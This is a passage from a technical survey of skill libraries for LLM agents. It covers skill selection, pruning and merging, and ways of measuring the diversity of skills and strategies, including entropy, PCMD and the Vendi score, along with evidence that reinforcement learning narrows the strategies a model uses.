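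A model can also choose the wrong skill when several have similar descriptions. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, built artificial libraries from a pool of 200 skill templates in eight domains, such as mathematics and translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, were given a task and the full list of skill descriptions, and had to reply with the identifier of one skill. Their accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and about 20% with 200. The fitted curves fall gradually, to about 70% at 50 skills and between 40% and 45% at 100, although Li calls the decline a phase transition.

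In a second experiment, Li separated the effect of similarity between skills from that of library size by giving each skill zero, one or two competitors. A competitor had a similar description but did something else, as with "calculate sum" and "compute average". Without competitors, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills. When the 20 skills were ten pairs of competitors, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

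These competing skills were similar but not interchangeable. True duplicates would do less harm at this step, because an agent can use either of two rewordings of the microwave skill, but it may fail the task if it confuses a microwave skill with a stove-burner skill. Retrieval by embedding saves the model from choosing among all 200 skills, but it shortlists those most similar to the query, which may be the ones that are hard to tell apart.

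In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with newer models. When agents failed with larger libraries, they usually called no skill at all. The benchmark pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks. The agent sees each skill's name and short description, and has to open the skill to read its procedure. To test library size, the researchers gave agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, always including the right one and choosing the rest at random. Performance fell mainly between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. Agents called a wrong skill in no more than a few percent of runs, mostly when that skill had a broad description such as "software-architecture".

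The two studies' results probably differ largely because of their designs. Li's prompt required an identifier, so a model could not decline to choose, while the random fillers in Han and colleagues' test would seldom resemble the right skill. A missed call matters as much to the feedback loop as a wrong one, because a skill the agent never opens gains no record.

In a separate comparison using OpenAI's Codex, Han and colleagues put the whole skill in the prompt from the start. Agents then applied the relevant skill more often, but followed its procedure about as well as before. A skill may therefore go unused because of its one-line description, even if its procedure is good. Li measured correct choices, and Han and colleagues measured skill calls, adherence to the procedure and task completion. Neither measured how evenly agents used the skills in a library over time.

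### Removing skills by their record

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines skill libraries that keep growing without removing skills based on their outcomes. Retrieval gets worse, unhelpful skills enter the prompt, and performance stops improving. The proposed remedy is to retire skills with poor outcomes, limit the number of active skills, and guide the model when it writes new ones. On held-out problems from a hard set of Python problems in the MBPP+ benchmark, first-attempt success rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% late in a 100-round run.

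Removing skills can also lower task success. When Zhang and colleagues made their system retire skills prematurely, success fell by 1.9 percentage points, but it barely changed (+0.2 points) when they gave the agent no skills at all. The difference is small, but it fits the newcomer example, where a few early failures can make a good skill look bad. Their main result concerns task success, so it doesn't show whether the smaller active library held more strategies or fewer.

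Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, use past outcomes for both retrieval and removal. Their system considers skills from the task's category, along with general ones, and ranks them by

score = (1 − *w*) × relevance + *w* × utility

The formula has no exploration bonus, but relevance can sometimes serve the same purpose. Suppose an established skill has a utility of 0.8, a new skill starts at 0, and *w* is 0.2. The new skill ranks higher if its relevance score exceeds the established skill's by more than 0.2. A skill for an unusual task could do this, but a second way of doing a familiar task probably could not, because it is about as relevant as the skill already there.

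SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below a threshold, or when a language model's votes, cast after reviewing rollouts, sum to less than zero. Retired skills go to what Hu and colleagues call a graveyard, and no new skill may reuse their names. The rule against duplicates also compares names, so the same advice could return, or appear twice, under different names. A good skill retired after unlucky results has no direct way to return to the library.

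SELM tests the whole changed library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the change only if the score improves. This protects against harmful edits, but the system could still drop a second working strategy if the first is enough for the test tasks. Hu and colleagues evaluate SELM by task performance on four benchmarks, which would not reveal such a loss.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows retired skills to return. It divides the training tasks into families and reserves one expert skill for each. A language model matches tasks to skills, giving the agent one shared skill and at most one expert. The system compares each expert's current success on a fixed set of tasks with its success on the same tasks when it joined the library. It retires an expert that keeps getting worse but saves it as a draft, which it can revise and test again. A draft that repeatedly fails to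 re-enter the library has to wait before another attempt.

The fixed tasks weaken the feedback loop because a skill's record no longer depends on how often the router chooses it. Reserving an expert for each family also keeps one kind of task from dominating the library. But if heating is one family, the microwave method and any alternative must share one skill, so the design spreads skills across kinds of tasks without preserving several strategies for any one kind. Feng and colleagues report average gains in task performance of 14.9 to 23.8 percentage points over agents with no skills, but these gains don't show how many strategies the agents kept.

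### Merging skills and forcing variety

Merging handles near-duplicates more directly than removing skills with poor records, since two copies of a good skill may both have excellent records. SkillX, which Ding and colleagues cover in their survey, merges similar skills and breaks up complex ones. It also invents practice tasks for tools that the agent has seldom used or often failed with. Merging alone can only reduce the number of entries, but the practice tasks could add new strategies, as the proposed goals did in Voyager. Ding and colleagues say SkillX aims to improve quality, richness and coverage, but their account includes no measurements of richness or coverage.

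*SkillRubric* (2026) decides which skills to merge by comparing them in three respects: when they apply, what they tell the agent to do, and how to judge the result. For each respect, it calculates the cosine similarity of the skills' embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and averages the three values. The system merges the most similar skills first and stops at a fixed threshold. A further check rejects a merger if the skills don't share an underlying procedure.

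Averaging these similarities is safer than comparing descriptions alone. Suppose two heating skills have similarities of 0.95 for when they apply, 0.50 for what to do and 0.80 for judging the result. The average is 0.75, so a threshold of 0.85 would keep them as separate skills, although their descriptions are almost the same.

*SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and revise skills over a series of tasks, gives some support for merging. Its strongest libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent revised as new variants of a task appeared. Weaker ones often split the same knowledge among many narrow skills. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can do. However, an error in a shared skill affects every task that relies on it, and *SkillFlow* reports that later tasks often inherit such errors. The effect of merging on diversity depends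 on the text of the merged skill. A merged heating skill, for example, could list both methods or keep only the more common one.

*MOSCOPT* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) keeps a fixed-size pool of skills and uses another text, the gating skill, to choose several of them for each step or task. It periodically removes the skills with the lowest utility, writes variants of the best ones, and merges pairs that have often succeeded together. Zhang and Yang recognise that these cycles can make the skills more alike, so the system forces new variety into the pool when two skills' similarity exceeds 0.85. They don't explain how they calculate the similarity or what the new material is. If the comparison uses the wording of the skills, a rewrite could bring the similarity below 0.85 without changing the strategy.

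Another of MOSCOPT's rules may have the opposite effect. It protects pairs of skills from removal once they have appeared together in enough successful rollouts. Because the rule uses the number of successes and not the success rate, a pair can become protected just by being used often. But MOSCOPT also protects skills that have been used too few times to judge fairly, which helps new skills.

The 0.85 rule is the most direct attempt here to prevent skills from becoming alike, but Zhang and Yang don't test it separately, so its effect on diversity and task success is unknown. Their full system averages 74.1 across five benchmarks, compared with 73.7 without merging pairs and 68.1 with random choice of skills. These scores measure only task success.

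### Heavy pruning in D2Skill

D2Skill combines UCB retrieval with large-scale removal. For each task, the agent makes eight rollouts, four with skills and four without. Each skill has a utility score, which moves halfway to a new value after each use. For a skill about the whole task, the new value is the success rate with skills minus the rate without them, so the skill gets no credit for tasks that the agent would have solved anyway. D2Skill also keeps step skills, which give advice for a particular moment, such as where to look after finding the fridge empty. For a step skill, the new value is the outcome of the rollout that used it minus the success rate without skills.

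Each of the two collections is limited to 300 skills. When one exceeds that limit, the system removes the skills with the lowest sum of utility and exploration bonus, except those less than ten training steps old. The bonus and the age exemption make new skills more likely to be retrieved and kept, but don't guarantee that the agent will try them.

Tu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld:

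| Version | Best success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Full D2Skill | 72.7% |
| Retrieval by similarity alone | 64.8% |
| No pruning | 57.8% |
| GRPO without skills | 53.9% |

Pruning appears to matter a lot in this comparison. The effect of exploration is less clear, because retrieval by similarity alone removes both the utility score and the UCB bonus. Tu and colleagues measure success and the average utility of skills, but not how varied the skills are or how evenly the agent uses them.

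In *G-Skill*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared D2Skill with their own system, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and counted the skills D2Skill removed. On ALFWorld, it evicted 502 skills (about 45% of the total) in 18 rounds of pruning and ended with 618. On WebShop, it evicted 950 (about 60%) in 21 rounds and ended with 621. Hou and colleagues describe the rule as removing skills with negative utility, but each collection ended with 309 to 311 skills, which fits the limit of 300 that Tu and colleagues describe, plus a few recent additions.

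Some of the evicted skills had been used heavily. The agent had retrieved "Use the visible mug at the coffeemachine instead of searching elsewhere" 316 times before the skill was evicted with a utility of −0.94. That score mostly reflects the most recent updates. Each update moves the score halfway to the new value, so four consecutive values of −1 take it from 0 to −0.94. All four could come from a single task on which the rollouts with skills failed and those without succeeded. Unlike the greedy rule with a simple average, D2Skill therefore doesn't protect a skill that has a long record. The library could lose a useful skill after a short run of bad luck, although advice this specific may well have deserved removal.

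Hou and colleagues blame the turnover on noisy estimates of each skill's value. In their tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, D2Skill did worse than plain GRPO, at 72.4% against 76.9% on ALFWorld and 54.4% against 62.8% on WebShop. But they didn't run D2Skill without pruning, so these results don't show that pruning caused the shortfall, and the comparison by Tu and colleagues suggests the opposite.

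Hou and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a measurement of diversity for D2Skill. The 310 whole-task skills that remained after pruning on WebShop came from 305 different task descriptions, so they were not concentrated on a few shopping requests. Their content could still overlap, since requests for a pink shirt and a grey shirt can both produce the advice to check the size and colour before buying.

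## Measuring the diversity of a repertoire

Counts of how often an agent used each skill are a better indicator of its variety than task success, and researchers can calculate diversity from them in several ways.

### Usage counts and effective numbers

Suppose an agent has ten skills and, over 100 rollouts, uses them 70, 10, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The quickest summary is the share of uses that go to the top skills, which is 70% for the top skill and 85% for the top three. This measure ignores how the remaining uses are divided, so the top skill's share would still be 70% if one other skill had all the other 30 uses.

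Entropy takes every skill into account. If *pᵢ* is the share of uses that went to skill *i*, then

entropy = −(sum of *pᵢ* × ln *pᵢ*)

The entropy of skill use is 0 when an agent uses only one skill, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when the agent uses *n* skills equally often. It is hard to interpret because it is logarithmic. An agent that uses 16 skills evenly has twice as many options as one that uses eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (2.77 against 2.08).

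An effective number removes the logarithm. It is the number of equally used skills that would give the same diversity value, and two versions of it are common:

| Measure | Example agent | Ten skills with equal use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top skill | 70% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| exp(entropy) | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 / (sum of squared shares) | 2.0 | 10 |

The ecologist Tuomisto (2017) defines diversity as an effective number, the number of equally common types that would give the observed average share. The two versions average the shares differently. Each of the 100 uses is assigned its skill's share of the total. The ordinary average of these 100 values is 0.51, about the share each of two equally common skills would have. Their geometric average is 0.31, which corresponds to 3.3 equally common skills.

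Small shares have more influence on a geometric average, so exp(entropy) is more sensitive to rare skills. If the agent also tried 20 new skills once each, exp(entropy) would more than double, to 6.9, while the version with squared shares would rise only to 2.8. Exp(entropy) is therefore better for checking whether alternatives are still in use, and the squared version is better for detecting a dominant habit. Two studies that both report an "effective number" may not be comparable, because they may have used different formulas.

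### Strategies among the successes

The same arithmetic applies to a policy's strategies if someone can tell which strategy each rollout used. Failures have to be left out, since many ways of failing are no use to anyone. For this purpose d'Aliberti and colleagues define pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

PCMD = 1 − (sum of *q꜀*²)

Here *q꜀* is the share of correct answers that use strategy *c*. PCMD is the chance that two correct answers, drawn at random, use different strategies, and 1/(1 − PCMD) is the squared-share effective number. In the earlier example, strategies A, B and C had 67%, 22% and 11% of the policy's successes, which gives a PCMD of 0.49. After the single training step, PCMD falls to 0.47, even though all three strategies became more likely.

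A more obvious measure is the number of distinct correct strategies in *K* attempts. Its expected value is

distinct@K = sum over strategies of [1 − (1 − *P* × *q꜀*)^*K*]

where *P* is the success rate. The trouble is that *P* appears in every term, so an agent can raise its count just by failing less. Consider two agents that each make eight attempts:

| Agent | Success rate | Shares of the successes | Distinct strategies expected | PCMD | Effective number |
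|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but varied | 20% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.27 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Strong but narrow | 100% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.67 | 0.185 | 1.2 |

The narrow agent has the higher count because the varied one seldom succeeds. Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, is even less informative about diversity because its formula, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*K*, doesn't include the strategy shares.

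PCMD is easiest to calculate by counting pairs. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the plate task succeed, five by the countertop route and two by the drawer route. The seven successes form 21 pairs, 10 of which combine the two routes, so the estimate is 10/21, or 0.48. Subtracting the sum of the squared shares from 1 would give only 0.41, because that method also pairs each success with itself.

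PCMD is undefined for tasks with fewer than two successes, and d'Aliberti and colleagues treat these values as missing, not as zero diversity. They weight tasks equally when averaging, and they require at least 20 usable tasks for each training method they compare. However, a better-trained agent has usable results on more of the hard tasks, so a change in average PCMD can partly reflect a different set of tasks.

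### A definition of collapse

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, formally define "correct-solution mode collapse". It occurs when training concentrates a policy's successes on a substantially smaller effective set of strategies and suppresses strategies that had a non-negligible probability at the start. Only solutions with a correct answer and valid reasoning count. The effective number of strategies is exp(entropy) over strategies, and the retention ratio is this number after training divided by its value before.

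For A, B and C, one training step lowers this effective number from 2.34 to 2.25, a retention of 96%. Yu and colleagues would call that a contraction. It counts as partial collapse only if retention falls below a threshold the researcher set beforehand, so the definition doesn't specify how small "substantially smaller" is. The definition also measures change, not breadth, so a model that had only one strategy before training can't collapse under it.

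The definition excludes two changes that resemble collapse. Moving probability from failures to successes is ordinary learning. Settling on one way of wording or carrying out a strategy is standardisation, which Yu and colleagues separate from loss of strategies with an exact identity:

entropy of successful solutions = entropy of strategies + average entropy within a strategy

If an agent always takes the countertop route but describes it in a hundred ways, the entropy on the left-hand side is high even though the strategy term is zero.

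Training software usually logs token entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about its next token. This measure doesn't separate differences in strategy from differences in wording, or successful attempts from failed ones. When Yu and colleagues compared failed and successful solutions to the same questions, the failures had higher token entropy in all 12 models they examined, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. A fall in token entropy may therefore mean only that the agent fails less often.

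### Use relative to the task mix

If an agent uses one skill on 70 of 100 tasks, but those 70 are all heating tasks and the skill is a good guide to heating, most of the concentration comes from the tasks. The effective number of task types is therefore a useful reference point. ALFWorld's training set has six task types in unequal proportions, and their effective number, exp(entropy), is 5.7. An agent that used exactly one good skill for each type, and a different one each time, would also score 5.7, whether its library held six skills or 600.

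A standard identity separates the part of skill use that task type explains from the rest:

entropy of skill use = mutual information + entropy within task types

Mutual information measures how much knowing the task type reduces uncertainty about which skill the agent will use. The remaining term is the entropy of skill use within each task type, averaged over types. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product, so total diversity equals diversity between task types multiplied by diversity within them. Ecologists split a region's diversity into diversity between sites and diversity within them in the same way, as Tuomisto describes.

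Take four equally common task types and four skills, each with a quarter of the uses:

| How the agent chooses | Total | Between types | Within a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill for each task type | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two skills for heating and cooling, two others for cleaning and looking | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Any skill for any task | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Usage counts can't distinguish these agents. The agent with one skill per task type has a varied library but no alternative when its heating skill fails. The agent that uses any skill for any task might have four good strategies for every task type, or it might be choosing at random. Only its success rate on each type would show which.

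The same problem arises in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to one or more of several sub-networks. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) therefore uses two scores. Utilisation is entropy divided by its maximum, and specialisation is mutual information divided by the smaller of the two variables' entropies. All three agents in the table would have a utilisation of 1, but their specialisation would be 1, 0.5 and 0.

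Use can become more even while matching the task less well. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), use of the experts became more even after the eighth pass through the training data, while its link to the category of the input weakened. More even use also does not guarantee better results. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a change to the router that raised its normalised entropy from 0.24 to 0.54, with no significant change in accuracy. Experts are parts of a network rather than texts, but both results are reasons to be wary of treating evenness as a goal.

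The split also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. If "household chores" is the only type, all the diversity lies within it. If every task is its own type, within-type diversity is the variety of skills the agent uses in repeated runs of one task. Among measures based on usage counts, this one bears most directly on mode collapse, but it requires running each task many times.

### Errors from small samples and large libraries

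A short log makes an agent look narrower than it is. If an agent uses 100 skills evenly, a log of 50 uses will contain only about 40 of them, and the effective number calculated from the squares of the observed shares will be about 34. Counting pairs, as for PCMD, removes the bias from the sum of squares but not the noise. When comparing two agents or two stages of training, a simple precaution is to draw the same number of uses from each.

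Short logs distort the split by task type in the opposite direction. If a task type appears only once in the log, only one skill can be recorded for it, so the agent's choice seems perfectly matched to the type. With many rare types, even an agent that picks skills at random will appear to specialise.

Library size causes trouble for any measure that divides by it. Suppose the agent with ten skills in use had 990 more in storage that it never touched. Its behaviour would be the same, but several common statistics would change:

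| Statistic | Library of 10 | Library of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, exp(entropy) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Entropy / maximum entropy | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Share of skills used at least once | 100% | 1% |
| Share of uses held by the top 10% of skills | 70% | 100% |

The top 10% of a 10-skill library is one skill, while the top 10% of a 1,000-skill library is 100 skills, more than the agent ever uses. A trained agent's library usually grows, so these statistics can change during training even if the agent's habits don't. *SkillBrew* (2026), a method for curating skill libraries, includes the share of skills retrieved at least once in its measure of coverage. That share is a reasonable measure of how much of the library goes unused, but it depends on the number of test tasks as well as the library's size.

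The number of entries can also overstate how varied a library is. *Agent Skills* finds that 46.3% of the published skills it examined share a name with at least one other. This suggests that many people have written skills for the same purpose, though skills with the same name may give different advice and so aren't necessarily duplicates.

Some rollouts involve no skill at all. Han and colleagues found that agents with more skills to choose from called none more often. If these rollouts are dropped, skill use in the remaining log may look perfectly even, so a usage report should include the number of rollouts without a skill call.

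### From skill texts to a picture

Usage counts treat every entry as a different skill, so five rewordings of the microwave skill count as five. To take similarity into account, researchers turn each entry's text into an embedding. An embedding model splits the text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token, which depends on the surrounding words. It then combines these lists into a single vector, often by averaging, and usually scales that vector to length 1. A common small model, MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

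Nobody can look at 384 dimensions, so papers often show the library as a scatter of dots made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure, which for a skill library runs as follows:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of skill vectors.
2. For each skill *i*, convert the distances into affinities, which are shares of attention that sum to 1 and go mostly to near neighbours. The affinity of skill *j* is exp(−distance*ᵢⱼ*² / 2σ*ᵢ*²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other skills.
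3. Choose the width σ*ᵢ* separately for each skill, so that everyone has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, which the user sets, typically to between 5 and 50.
4. Average the two affinities of each pair, so that *i* and *j* have one value between them.
5. Place a dot for each skill on a flat page and compute affinities between the dots, with a formula that falls off more slowly with distance.
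6. Move the dots, a little at a time, to bring the affinities on the page closer to the original ones.

After the third step, the area of a cluster no longer shows how varied its skills are. σ is small in a tight group of near-copies and large in a loose group, so each skill ends up with a similar number of neighbours and the groups appear similar in size. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they look about the same size. *t-viSNE* (2020) shows the same effect with three clusters of different density. Fifty rewordings of the microwave skill could therefore cover about as much of the page as fifty skills that differ in substance.

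The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this spacing well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well.

Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the affinity formula by the same factor, which cancels. Rescaling all the distances makes no difference either, since the kernel widths adjust. Any t-SNE plot of well-separated clusters could therefore have come from data with almost no separation. For a real dataset of 2,638 cells, they built a second dataset with much weaker clusters and an almost indistinguishable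 plot.

For example, two hypothetical libraries each have 20 skills in two groups of ten, and skills from different groups have a similarity of 0.5. In the first library, skills in the same group have a similarity of 0.95, so they are nearly copies. In the second, skills in the same group have a similarity of 0.545, barely higher than between groups. The squared distances within and between groups are 0.1 and 1 in the first library, and 0.91 and 1 in the second. Adding 9 to both of the first library's squared distances and dividing by 10 gives those of the second, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture of both libraries.

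Other features of a t-SNE plot can mislead too. Wattenberg and colleagues got dramatic clumps from random noise at a perplexity of 2. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point as far away from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. This is a problem for a repertoire because the lone unusual skill may be the alternative someone hoped to find.

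t-SNE is still useful. Earlier theory guarantees that it will show compact, well-separated clusters when the data have them, and it is a convenient way to find groups of neighbouring skills to read. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances. Shi and colleagues also rely on a t-SNE plot for their claim that Skill1 uses a diverse library.

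### The Memento-Skills plots

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its language model's weights fixed and improves by writing and revising skills. Starting from the same five skills each time, the agent built a library of 41 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and one of 235 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight academic subjects. The paper includes a t-SNE plot of each library and describes the larger one as spread over "a much wider embedding space" and grouped into coherent clusters, each representing a capability in some domain.

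The 235 skills very plausibly cover a wider range of subjects than the 41, given the questions they came from, but the plots can't establish this. t-SNE arranges each library separately, so distances on one plot can't be compared with distances on the other. It also pushes dots apart, so 235 dots generally need more room than 41, even if many of the skills repeat the same content. The claim about coherent clusters is easier to defend, since anyone can check it by reading the skills that lie close together.

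*Memento-Skills* also links the plots to performance. It suggests that new rounds of learning fill the gaps between clusters until the space is densely covered, which would explain why later rounds bring smaller gains. Testing this would require measuring distances between the original embeddings, because gaps in a plot may not be gaps in the original space. Dense coverage also doesn't mean that the agent will use most of its skills. On GAIA, most of the skills that the agent had improved during training were never used in testing, because the test questions were too different from the training questions.

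### Similarity in the original space

Diversity can be calculated from the embeddings without plotting them. The simplest measure is the mean similarity over all pairs of skills. If two heating skills have a similarity of 0.95 and a third, unrelated skill has a similarity of 0 to both, the mean over the three pairs is 0.32, which doesn't obviously correspond to any amount of variety.

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, gives an effective number instead. It starts from a table of the similarities between all the skills:

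| | Heating 1 | Heating 2 | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Heating 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Next, divide every entry by the number of skills, here three, and find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. These measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of independent directions, and they always sum to 1. Here they are 0.650, 0.333 and 0.017. The two heating skills share one large direction, the unrelated skill has its own, and the small remainder is the difference between the two heating skills. Treating the eigenvalues as shares gives

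Vendi score = exp(0.65 × 0.431 + 0.333 × 1.099 + 0.017 × 4.094) = exp(0.714) ≈ 2.04

The library has three entries but only about two effective skills. If the two heating skills were exact copies, the score would be 1.89 rather than 2, because one piece of advice would fill two-thirds of the library. A score just above 2 therefore includes a small contribution from the difference in their wording.

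The Vendi score can distinguish libraries that have the same mean similarity. For example, if four skills form two pairs of exact copies, with nothing in common between the pairs, their mean pairwise similarity is 0.33 and their Vendi score is 2.0. Four skills that each have a similarity of one-third to every other skill have the same mean, but their Vendi score is 3.5. The score also separates the two libraries that could share a t-SNE picture, giving 2.3 effective skills for the library of near-copies and 7.5 for the other.

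Friedman and Dieng extend the score to items with unequal weights, so it can account for both how similar the skills are and how often each is used. Suppose the two heating skills each have 45% of the uses and the unrelated skill has 10%. The usage counts alone give an exp(entropy) of 2.6, the texts alone give a score of 2.04, and the weighted score is 1.5. The weighted score is lowest because 90% of the uses go to two skills that give nearly the same advice.

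*SkillBrew* measures diversity by the volume that the skill embeddings span. Near-copies shrink this volume, so the measure suits a system for removing redundancy. But a plain volume drops to zero if any two entries are identical, whatever else the library contains, so it works less well as a measure of overall variety.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures. They built series of 10,000-item datasets, varying either the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes, or the distance between them, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than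 both on all three kinds of variation, and Su and colleagues advise against it. They tested single sentences, so the ranking of measures may differ for page-long skills.

The embedding model matters as much as the formula. In tests, a model trained to recognise style could not capture differences in topic. Models also differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated texts. If a model assigns a similarity of 0.5 to every pair of skills in a library of 20 unrelated skills, the library's Vendi score is only about 8. The score is therefore best used to compare libraries under one embedding model, not as a literal count of effective skills.

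### Text and behaviour

All these similarity measures compare the text of the skills, which may not reflect what the agent does with them. An agent will behave very differently when following two nearly identical texts if one tells it to use the microwave and the other the stove burners. It can also take the same six actions when following two texts that have little wording in common.

Text similarity seems to be an imperfect but not useless guide to which skill will help. *Memento-Skills* trained its skill router's embedding model on requests that a skill could handle and on requests that used the same vocabulary but needed another tool. On 140 artificial requests, the trained model ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model, a gain of about eight requests. Success on real tasks rose only from 79% to 80%.

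A retrieval log records which skills an agent fetched, but not whether the agent followed them. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), an agent working in the image editor GIMP built a library of 27 skills and fetched at least one in 82.4% of valid rollouts. Of the recorded calls, 43.3% fetched a skill that came from a different task, which is good evidence that the agent shared skills between tasks. A more direct test of a skill's effect is to replay a task without it, as *SkillBrew* does to measure a skill's contribution to success. Comparing the strategies in rollouts with and without the skill would show its contribution to variety.

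To measure behaviour itself, one has to compare rollouts. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the Vendi score to trajectories, the record of what an agent did, in a setting where a "skill" is a learned behaviour and not a text. The choice of measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent rely on a few entries? | Effective number of skills in use | Usage log |
| Does it have several skills for one kind of task? | Entropy within task types | Usage log with task types |
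| Do the library's entries repeat one another? | Vendi score | Skill texts |
| Does the agent consult varied advice? | Vendi score weighted by use | Skill texts and usage log |
| Can it solve one task in several ways? | PCMD or effective number of strategies | Repeated rollouts, labelled by strategy |
| Has training narrowed its strategies? | Retention ratio | The same, before and after training |

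Labelling rollouts by strategy is the hardest of these requirements. Yu and colleagues used a language model to group solutions by their core method and had people check the grouping. This works for free-form reasoning but depends on the model's judgement. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided a judge by using tasks where a program can identify the strategy. In one task, the agent writes a short function that must return a divisor for each of four numbers, and two functions count as the same strategy if they return the same four divisors. The rule is consistent and quick to apply, but it treats a function that returns 2 as a divisor of 18 as a different strategy from one that returns 3, though many people would call these the same method with different answers.

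For the plate task, a program could classify each rollout's strategy from the agent's actions. If it recorded only the appliance, every success would count as the same strategy, because burners never heat plates. If it instead recorded the exact order in which the agent opened the drawers, nearly every rollout that involved a search could count as a new strategy. The effective number of strategies in the same 100 rollouts could be 1 or 50, so a figure for behavioural diversity means little without the rule used to distinguish strategies.

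## How far training narrows the strategies that work

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the strategies that work for a model comes from ModeBench, a benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built from tasks in which a program can tell strategies apart. Most other evidence comes from pass@k, which counts solved problems rather than strategies. Few researchers have counted strategies in agents that use tools.

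### Five kinds of problem with many right answers

For each answer, ModeBench's programs check whether it is correct and which strategy it represents:

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers differ if | Known strategies per problem, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Finish colouring a graph so that no neighbours match | They assign different colours | 4–12, mean 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculations differ by more than the order of terms | 2–8, mean 4.5 |
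| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The functions return different divisors | 16–1,512, mean 229 |
| MathIR | Pick steps from a menu to solve a linear equation | The equation passes through different forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients within nutritional limits | They use different ingredients | 8–40, mean 18 |

In Countdown and MathIR, the strategies are different ways to reach the same result, while in graph colouring and PantryPlan they are different valid results. In all five tasks, the model gives a single answer without tools or intermediate feedback.

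Each domain has five difficulty levels, and the same rule distinguishes strategies at every level. Level 2 adds complexity, such as a fourth number in Countdown. The researchers tuned Levels 3 to 5 to be about as hard for Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters as Level 1 is for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. This worked everywhere except Level 4 of MathIR.

The main experiments trained three models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 384 Level 1 problems per domain. They compared three objectives: GRPO; Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives a success more weight when few rollouts in its group succeed. Each combination had five runs with different random seeds. Before and after training, the models answered each of 128 separate test problems 32 times.

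### What training removed

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PCMD (the chance that two correct answers to a problem use different strategies) fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of domain and objective. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

D'Aliberti and colleagues counted how many correct strategies each model found in eight attempts, not counting the first strategy. Training with GRPO or Dr. GRPO reduced the average by 98% to 99% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 42% to 72% for the two larger ones.

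The smallest model's Python results show that this can also harm accuracy. Before training, its eight attempts at a problem were nearly always eight different texts. After Dr. GRPO, all eight were identical in every run, so the extra attempts were useless. One run solved every test problem and another solved only 17%. The average over five runs was 34%, which is what one run at 100% and four at 17% would give. Concentrating early on one strategy can therefore lock in a poor strategy as firmly as a good one. Using 50% more rollouts, through longer training or larger groups, didn't help, as the average PCMD across the five domains stayed at 0.013 or below.

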